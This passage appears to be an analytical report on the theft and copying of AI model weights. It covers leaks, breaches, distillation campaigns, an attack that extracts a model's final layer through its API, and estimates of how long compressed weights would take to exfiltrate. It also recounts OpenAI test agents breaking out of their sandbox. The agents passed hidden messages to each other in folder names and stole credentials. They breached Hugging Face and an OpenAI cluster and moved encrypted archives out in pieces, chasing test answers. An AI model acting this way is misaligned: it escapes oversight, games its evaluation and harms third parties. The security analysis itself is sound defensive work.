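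The saving was small, however, and it didn't last. In early May 2023 the company MosaicML released MPT-7B, a model it had trained from scratch for about $200,000 and rated as good as the smallest Llama. Unlike Llama, it was free for commercial use. Replacing the smallest leaked model would therefore have cost about $200,000 at most, and two months after the leak a comparable model was free. Few of the hobbyists who downloaded Llama would have spent that much on training anyway.

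Meta lost little, since it wasn't selling Llama, and in July it released the successor, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. Llama was also well behind the frontier within days, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. The case supports the premise that finished weights are cheap to reuse. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that had spent $1 billion on a model and needed the income from it.

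### The Mistral model

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

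Mensch didn't ask for the files to come down. He left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral.

People wanted the leaked files even though the most precise of them used only about 5 bits per weight. That fits RAND's advice to assume that a thief would settle for 4 bits. Hobbyists converted the files to the usual 16-bit format and built further models from them. The conversion made the model easier to modify but couldn't restore the lost precision. The hobbyists had no licence from Mistral, so a business that used their models would have taken a legal risk.

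The hobbyists got the results of Mistral's training for free, though Mistral had paid for only part of that training. According to Mensch, the company built the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta gives away. Mistral had also published a somewhat weaker model, Mixtral, the month before, so, as with Llama, anyone who wanted a free model could legally get one that was nearly as good.

### Fireworks AI

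Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and, according to Fireworks (2026), helps them train custom models, increasingly built on open ones. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. In an update on 9 November, the company said the intruder had accessed both in a limited number of accounts.

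Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as listing "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks has not named the customers whose models these were. "Incomplete" could mean part of a weights file, which may be useless by itself, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which is a working model. A Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), uses the second meaning and describes the models as half-finished.

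The models were probably customised versions of open ones, in which case a thief would have saved only the cost of customising them. The private data customers used for the customisation might be worth more.

The intruders were probably after access to language models instead. Fireworks connects the breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access, a trade known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and up to $1 million in total before the victims cut off access. At the $14 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2, $100,000 buys about 7 billion output tokens.

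For many criminals, stealing access to a model is more practical than stealing its weights. They don't have to find the file, move it or rent chips, and the victim pays for inference as well as training. But the access ends once the victim cancels the stolen key, and any safeguards the provider applies stay in place. A thief who wants to use a model for years, or without restrictions, still needs the weights.

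A second intrusion on 24 October came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal reports that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks' customers therefore depended on the security of a provider they may never have heard of.

### Insiders who took the know-how

The most serious criminal case against an insider at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run AI models in its data centres. The charges did not concern model weights.

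Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google became suspicious only in December 2023. By then Ding had founded an AI company in China and was telling investors that he could build a computing system for AI based on Google's technology.

These files would have helped a company build a data centre and train models in it more cheaply, but the company would still have had to do the training run, which stolen weights would have made unnecessary. The files were also far smaller than a frontier model, so Google's failure to notice Ding taking them doesn't mean that it would have missed a transfer of weights.

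Elon Musk's xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential information about its Grok models to a personal storage system. The public accusation did not single out Grok's weights. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI. The same judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

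xAI made its accusations against Li in a civil dispute, so they are weaker evidence than Ding's conviction. In both cases, the person accused already had legitimate access to the material. RAND's experts had warned about such insiders, but what Ding took and Li allegedly took was closer to what the 2026 RAND report calls algorithmic insights than to model weights.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but is not believed to have reached its training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

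According to TheBlaze, which relayed the newspaper's account, the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, which may have been right, but outsiders had no chance to check.

OpenAI was more open about a later attack through TanStack, a set of free software tools for programmers. Attackers put malicious code into the tools, a supply-chain attack of the kind RAND describes, and the code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that the company found no evidence of stolen intellectual property or a breach of its production systems.

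Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, and nobody has reported that an outsider used the stolen design details to train a model. Both intrusions reached systems where employees communicate or write code, which are usually easier to enter than the servers that hold a company's best models. An attacker might find passwords there, or learn where the weights are and who can access them.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

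In a third incident, the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. In July 2026 the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards and placed the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. The models could still reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages and had its own connection to the internet.

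OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion in detail. In outline, the models, running as agents that could issue commands by themselves, took these steps:

1. On 8 July they got Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for them. They also used the names of folders on the server to leave messages for one another.
2. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.
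3. The next day, an agent uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some of their own files, including a credential for internal systems.
4. Agents then used a second flaw to run their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters.

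The agents broke in to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them. The break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and some internal data. They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another hacking test. They encrypted a 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. Someone stealing weights might do much the same with far more data. The largest CyberGym file was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of the 900-gigabyte model in the earlier examples.

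OpenAI's summary mentions no theft of model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is less conclusive. It reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. This does not rule out copying, but a thief would have little reason to copy public models, which anyone can download. The weights worth stealing are those that companies store privately on Hugging Face, which was still assessing whether the intruders had reached any customer data.

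The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. It adds that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the known routes, and testing resumed two days later.

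Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but didn't know who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies didn't find out until 20 July, after a new alert on 19 July, that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

By the time of that alert, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days. Someone stealing the 900-gigabyte model over the same period would have had to send out:

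900 gigabytes ÷ 11 days ≈ 82 gigabytes a day, or just under 1 megabyte a second

That is slower than many home connections, though a steady flow of that size might have set off an alarm sooner than the agents' small transfers did. The thief would also need read access to the weights, which an intruder in a test environment may not have.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible so that no one could run it. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint it had since found. It also removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them. RAND had warned about forgotten copies, and OpenAI took almost a week to find one while actively looking.

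No one has reported that the models tried to steal weights, but they escaped their restrictions, collected credentials, gained control of a research cluster and moved files out through public websites. These are many of the steps a thief inside the company would have to take. A model acting as an insider is therefore more plausible than it was when RAND drew up its classes of attacker in 2024.

### How much the lack of known thefts proves

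The publicly known cases are not a representative sample of all thefts. The Llama and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers wanted others to have the files. A state that keeps a copy for its own analysts does not want to share it, so even if many such thefts occurred, they might leave no public trace.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a theft has happened and q the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If there is no public case, the chance of a hidden theft is:

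p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

Suppose that p, the chance of a theft, is 20% before considering the public record. If q, the share of thefts that become public, is 90%, the lack of a known case lowers the chance of a theft to 2.4%. If q is 10%, the chance only falls to 18.4%. These percentages are invented, but q is surely high for a thief who publishes the weights and probably low for a capable intelligence service. The public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted the weights of a top closed model online, but weak evidence that no state has obtained them.

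The public hears of a secret theft only if the company notices it and someone talks. Google took 19 months to become suspicious of Ding. Noticing a theft is probably harder than the delays in the known cases suggest, because those cases don't include thieves whom companies never caught.

Even a company that knows about a break-in may not know what the intruder took. Fireworks at first found no evidence that an intruder had accessed customers' models. Even with an outside firm investigating, it took a month to confirm the access. A company's statement that it has found no evidence of theft is more reliable after a long investigation with complete logs than in the first week.

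Companies also have reasons to stay silent, since news of a theft could frighten customers and investors. OpenAI kept quiet about a hack in 2023 because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. The same reasoning would have allowed it to keep quiet about a stolen model, since the weights belong to OpenAI. Newer duties to report incidents may make it harder for companies to conceal thefts.

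However, large developers are not very good at keeping secrets. The 2023 breach reached the press even though the executives had decided not to announce it, and a theft of weights would be much bigger news. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had discovered one a year or two ago, many employees, investigators and officials would probably know by now, and one of them might well have told a reporter. This argument doesn't apply to a theft that the company never noticed.

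Outsiders would find it hard to interpret signs of a secret theft in other developers' models. A rival's new model might resemble a closed one because somebody stole the weights, or because the rival trained it on the closed model's answers, which requires no break-in.

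## Copying a model through its answers instead of its weights

A paying customer can copy part of a model's ability without breaking into any computer systems. Extraction infers some of the model's weights from its outputs, while distillation trains a different model on its answers. Extraction has recovered only a small part of any commercial language model. Distillation is common throughout the industry and has become a subject of dispute between the United States and China.

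### Computing weights from outputs

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact weights from a commercial language model through its API. They used the last step of the calculation, which gives every possible next token a score:

z = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, and g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes from it. W is the final layer, a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The result, z, is the list of scores.

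The attack works because h is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest of Meta's original Llama models from 2023, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but its h is 8,192. Each prompt produces 32,000 scores, yet the lists of scores can differ from one another in only 8,192 independent ways. An attacker who can see the scores proceeds like this:

1. Send more than h random prompts and record the list of scores for each.
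2. Count the independent directions among the lists. The count stops rising at h, which reveals how wide the model is.
3. Split the recorded scores into their independent parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. This gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h table.

No commercial API showed customers the full list of scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to the model's usual favourite, token r. The log probabilities, y, then gave each token's original score relative to the favourite's:

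zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the full list for one prompt.

Recovering the final layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two small OpenAI models. The researchers also found the hidden dimension, h, of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the value but asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost $2,000 for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo and $8,000 for another, but they did not extract it, to protect the weights.

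The attack misses nearly the whole model. In the original 65-billion-weight Llama model, the final layer holds 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, which is not enough to run a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the calculations there are not linear. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed, refusing requests that combine a bias with log probabilities, would raise the cost about tenfold.

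### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

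This kind of training, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

The teacher can also clean up training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Many American developers hide this reasoning, so distillers ask the model to imagine and narrate how it might have reached an answer it has already given.

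Much distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. The practice isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using a model's answers to build competing ones.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, put this at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At the $14 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2's output, that much text would cost:

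150 billion × $14 ÷ 1 million = $2.1 million

400 billion × $14 ÷ 1 million = $5.6 million

Claude's prices differ, and the companies probably paid less by using subscriptions and resellers. Even so, the three together would have spent about 1% of what a top training run cost in 2025.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and lets them build frontier models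 much faster and for less money.

The advisory details who copied which model and how. It describes "transfer stations", which are unofficial resellers that hide where a request comes from, and pools of premium subscriptions shared among developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all reported campaigns of this kind before the advisory came out, which supports its general account.

There is much less evidence on savings. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting of the costs. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But CNAS cites an estimate that all the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $90,000 at $14 per million tokens. Adding that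 cost would hardly change the $5.6 million figure. If DeepSeek received a subsidy, it was the money American companies had spent to make their models able to give those answers.

Some of the dates also don't fit. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, among the teacher models for R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. However, they date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released.

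Another doubtful claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone during that time. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot could have collected answers quickly, since MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but Moonshot had little time to turn them into a large improvement.

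The agencies infer that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not allege that the government directed them.

### Replies to the accusation

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

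Much of the disagreement is about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks several other factors matter at least as much.

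Outsiders cannot determine how much distilled data improved a Chinese model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without that data. CNAS estimates that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the original model nor the data.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes punishing the fraud in distillation campaigns rather than distillation itself, because a ban on distillation would be unenforceable. He argues that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List over distillation.

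### How much ability the copy gets

A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, whereas a stolen copy loses nothing except a little performance if the thief compresses it. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, using two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

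| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model comes within three points of R1 on MATH but falls more than nine points short on GPQA. The smallest does only a little better on GPQA than random guessing among four answers. A developer that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

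DeepSeek could train these students on R1's full reasoning, an advantage that someone distilling a closed model often lacks. But it didn't train them further with reinforcement learning, which a serious competitor would do.

That later training may make a student better than its teacher in some areas. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that covertly distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. But overall, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Distillation has not closed that gap, though it is only one influence on it.

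Copying a model through its answers transfers its safeguards less well than its abilities. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned Congress that a student model gets the teacher model's capabilities without its safeguards. Someone who steals the weights gets a model that still has its trained refusals, though removing them may take little effort.

### What the copier still has to pay for

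A thief can skip training, but a distiller needs a base model, chips for further training, and researchers who can make the training work. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, followed by more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), someone at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other companies' models, similarly writes that distilled data gives the student a start, but the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

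Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings are larger for a developer that wants only a narrow skill. Moonshot's situation suggests that a follower still needs a lot of computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

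### Detection and defence

Distillers have to keep asking questions, so their activity passes through the provider's systems for weeks or months, while a theft of weights may involve only one large transfer. But each question can look like ordinary use. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, spread over 24,000 accounts, average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

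Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, similar prompts, or new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. But they don't always see enough of the activity to find these patterns. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. And if a distiller spreads the work over several providers, each sees only part of it.

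The defences against this kind of copying hardly overlap with those that protect weights. Encryption, guarded servers and staff vetting do nothing against a customer who receives the answers as part of the service. A limit on outgoing data doesn't help much either, unless it also limits ordinary customers. Providers can instead verify identities, ban accounts and hide the model's reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic also stopped users in October 2026 from editing the conversation history in ways that helped them extract reasoning.

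The three agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. This could spoil their training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and might never find out.

### Whether distillation makes theft less attractive

For a company that can train its own models, distillation is probably the better choice. In the earlier invented example, replacing a model cost $1 billion and a successful theft saved $900 million, but an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success saved only $45 million on average. If distillation cut the replacement cost to $250 million and the answers cost $5 million, it would save $745 million. Theft would need about an 84% chance of success to match that, or a 57% chance even if distillation halved the replacement cost instead.

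This leaves out the distilled model's weaknesses and the time needed to train it, both of which make theft more attractive. It also leaves out the consequences of getting caught, which are likely to be much worse for someone who steals the weights than for a customer who broke the terms of service.

Distillation is not an alternative to stealing weights for a thief who can't train models. It also doesn't work for an intelligence service that wants an exact copy to use in secret and without the owner's filters. A criminal group might instead download an open-weight model, possibly one whose developer had distilled an American model.

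The scale of the distillation campaigns shows strong demand for American models' abilities. It is weaker evidence of a willingness to steal weights, because buying answers under a false name takes far less skill and risk than breaking into a guarded data centre. If providers got better at stopping distillation, some distillers could try to steal weights instead. A developer can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model off the market, but this gives outsiders who want its abilities more reason to steal the weights.

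## Experiments on moving weights out of a data centre

A model's size gives its owner some protection, because an intruder who can read the weights still has to get terabytes of data out unnoticed. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that a developer can take advantage of this by capping outgoing traffic, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a defence based on the same idea.

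This protection depends on how small a thief can make the file without ruining the model. Brown and colleagues studied this in January 2026 by compressing small models and calculating how long it would take to steal a large one. They didn't move any weights out of a real data centre. The paper also tests some defences.

### The scenario and the formula

In the scenario, the attacker can already read the weights on a server that runs the model for customers, but has no physical access to the server. The developer limits the server's traffic to what customers need and inspects it, so the weights can leave only inside answers to accounts the attacker controls. The theft fails if the developer notices it before the whole file is out.

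The time needed, T, is:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

T is a number of days here, not the cost of theft as in the earlier formula. If the chance of detection each day is p, the chance of finishing undetected is:

(1 − p)^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Brown and colleagues' value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the uncompressed model | 2.88 × 10¹³ bits |
| c | Compressed size as a share of the original | 1/32 (1 if uncompressed) |
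| E | Data each account receives per day | 240,000 bits for ten pages of text |
| N | Accounts the attacker uses each day | 200,000 |
| s | Share of that data that can carry stolen weights | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 |

For an uncompressed model and text only, the calculation is:

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day

2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days

0.999^6,000 ≈ 0.2%

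With the model compressed to 1/32 of its size:

6,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 188 days

0.999^188 ≈ 83%

Compression thus shortens the theft from an impractical 16 years to about six months, and it would then probably succeed. If each account also receives one image a day, E rises to 12.24 million bits, and the theft takes about 118 days uncompressed or 3.7 days compressed. Adding half an hour of audio per account cuts the compressed time to under five hours.

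### How realistic the inputs are

The values for N and s are upper limits. Brown and colleagues assume that the service has 100 million daily users and that an attacker could control at most 0.2% of them without arousing suspicion. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 used about 24,000 accounts. With that many accounts and the same ten pages a day, the compressed theft would take 1,563 days and have a 21% chance of success.

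Fewer accounts would suffice if each were used more heavily, because only the total number of tokens matters. Over 188 days, the 200,000 accounts would receive about 250 billion tokens. That is within the range estimated for the distillation campaigns and would cost $3.5 million at OpenAI's price for GPT-5.2.

Brown and colleagues assume that each account receives ten pages a day, which was generous when they chose it. They cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is 1,000 words, or two pages, for each of 100 million users. Use has grown since then. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that a single user goes through 100 billion tokens a month, while all 200,000 accounts in the scenario would together receive about 40 billion. That user's total may include text sent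 to the model, which is of no use to a thief, and a thief posing as such a heavy user would be conspicuous. Even so, a developer whose customers use that much text has to allow far more outgoing traffic than the scenario assumes.

The image figures are less certain than the text figures. The value of 0.1 for s comes from published research on text. For simplicity, Brown and colleagues also use it for images, audio and video, though they think the true share may be higher for those. They also assume that the server holding the weights can send data at the rate that images require. But if separate machines produce the images, the language model's server may need to send those machines only short text instructions.

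### Why a thief can compress more than a provider

A company that serves a compressed model has to decompress the weights every time the model generates a token, so it needs a format that chips can read quickly and that loses little of the model's quality. According to Brown and colleagues, earlier work compressed models at most about fourfold while keeping quality high.

A thief only has to unpack the file once, so unpacking can be slow. The thief can also accept a damaged copy, because further training can repair much of the damage.

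The researchers' method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. The file then records only which pattern each group uses. The method repeats this on the remaining errors, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text and then on examples of instructions and answers.

The researchers tested two models from the Chinese company Alibaba on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they used AQLM, a leading compression method designed for running models.

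| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU, Brown and colleagues' method | MMLU, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. Repair training used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion in the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same repair training, no better than guessing, so the compressed copy's ability came from the original weights rather than the repair.

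The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. But its repair training used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, even though it had almost five times as many weights. Longer repair training might have recovered much of the loss. Because the two tests differ in both model size and amount of repair training, they can't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

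The experiments also leave the cost of repairing a frontier model very uncertain. Suppose the model has 1.8 trillion weights and cost $1 billion to train on 15 trillion tokens. If repair took the same share of the training data as for Qwen2-1.5B, 0.014%, it would cost about $140,000. If it took the same number of tokens per weight, it would need 1.2 trillion tokens and cost about $80 million. The thief would also need the chips and staff to train a very large model, which would rule out most criminal groups.

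### The claim of 16- to 100-fold compression

An earlier workshop version of the research, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The 2026 paper claims 16-fold to 100-fold, with good evidence near the bottom of that range and weak evidence at the top.

The best-supported result is 14-fold compression, from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15. Compressing Qwen2-1.5B 28-fold, to 0.58 bits per weight, lowered its MMLU score by eight points, which is more than a minimal trade-off. The exfiltration example assumes 32-fold compression, to 0.5 bits per weight, of a model over 250 times larger than Qwen2-7B.

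The formula shows how much depends on that assumption. These figures are for text only, with the other inputs unchanged:

| Bits per weight | Compression | Days | Chance of success | Evidence that the copy would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 6,000 | 0.2% | It is an exact copy |
| 4 | 4-fold | 1,500 | 22% | Companies already use models at this level |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 431 | 65% | MMLU test of a small model |
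| 0.5 | 32-fold | 188 | 83% | Assumed; the nearest test is at 0.58 bits |
| 0.1 | 160-fold | 38 | 96% | Reconstruction error only |

The first fourfold reduction, from 16 bits per weight to 4, requires no new research, and some developers make it themselves. NVIDIA says Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, uses 4-bit weights from its fine-tuning stage onwards. For such a model, going down to 0.5 bits is an eightfold reduction rather than a 32-fold one. *Kimi K3*, the developer's own description, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At 0.5 bits per weight, a closed model of that size would take 292 days to steal, rather than 188.

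Other researchers have compressed models to less than 1 bit per weight. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tolerable losses at 0.5 bits, the level in the exfiltration example. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that its method at 0.9 bits outperforms 2-bit methods, and includes tests on a model with 13 billion weights. Both methods aim to produce models that can run in compressed form, which is a stricter requirement than a thief would face. Still, *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) describes compression to 2 bits or lower as substantially harder than compression to 3 or 4.

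The most extreme figure, 0.1 bits per weight, comes from Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues measured its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original weights and the compressed ones. They found very little error even at 0.1 bits per weight, but did not have the resources to test what the compressed model could do.

A low reconstruction error can be misleading when a model's weights are small. If every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, replacing them all with zero gives a mean squared error of 0.0004. If the weights are 0.01 or −0.01, the error is only 0.0001, but the resulting model is just as useless. Larger models often have smaller weights, which could explain part of the improvement with size that Brown and colleagues observed.

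Information theory gives another reason for caution. For independent random numbers that follow a bell curve, the smallest possible error with b bits per number is:

error = variance × 2^(−2b)

At 1.15 bits per weight, this error is 20% of the error from replacing every weight with zero. At 0.1 bits it is 87%, so almost nothing of the original would remain. Real weights are not independent, and a method that exploits the patterns among them can do better, but the patterns would have to be very strong to allow a faithful copy at 0.1 bits.

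The file also has to hold what the model has learned. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in small GPT-type models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on this and earlier work. A file with 0.1 bits per weight could hold at most a thirty-sixth of what Morris and colleagues measured. A model may not use its full capacity, and a thief may not need every fact it has learned, but a model near that capacity would lose most of what it had learned if compressed this far.

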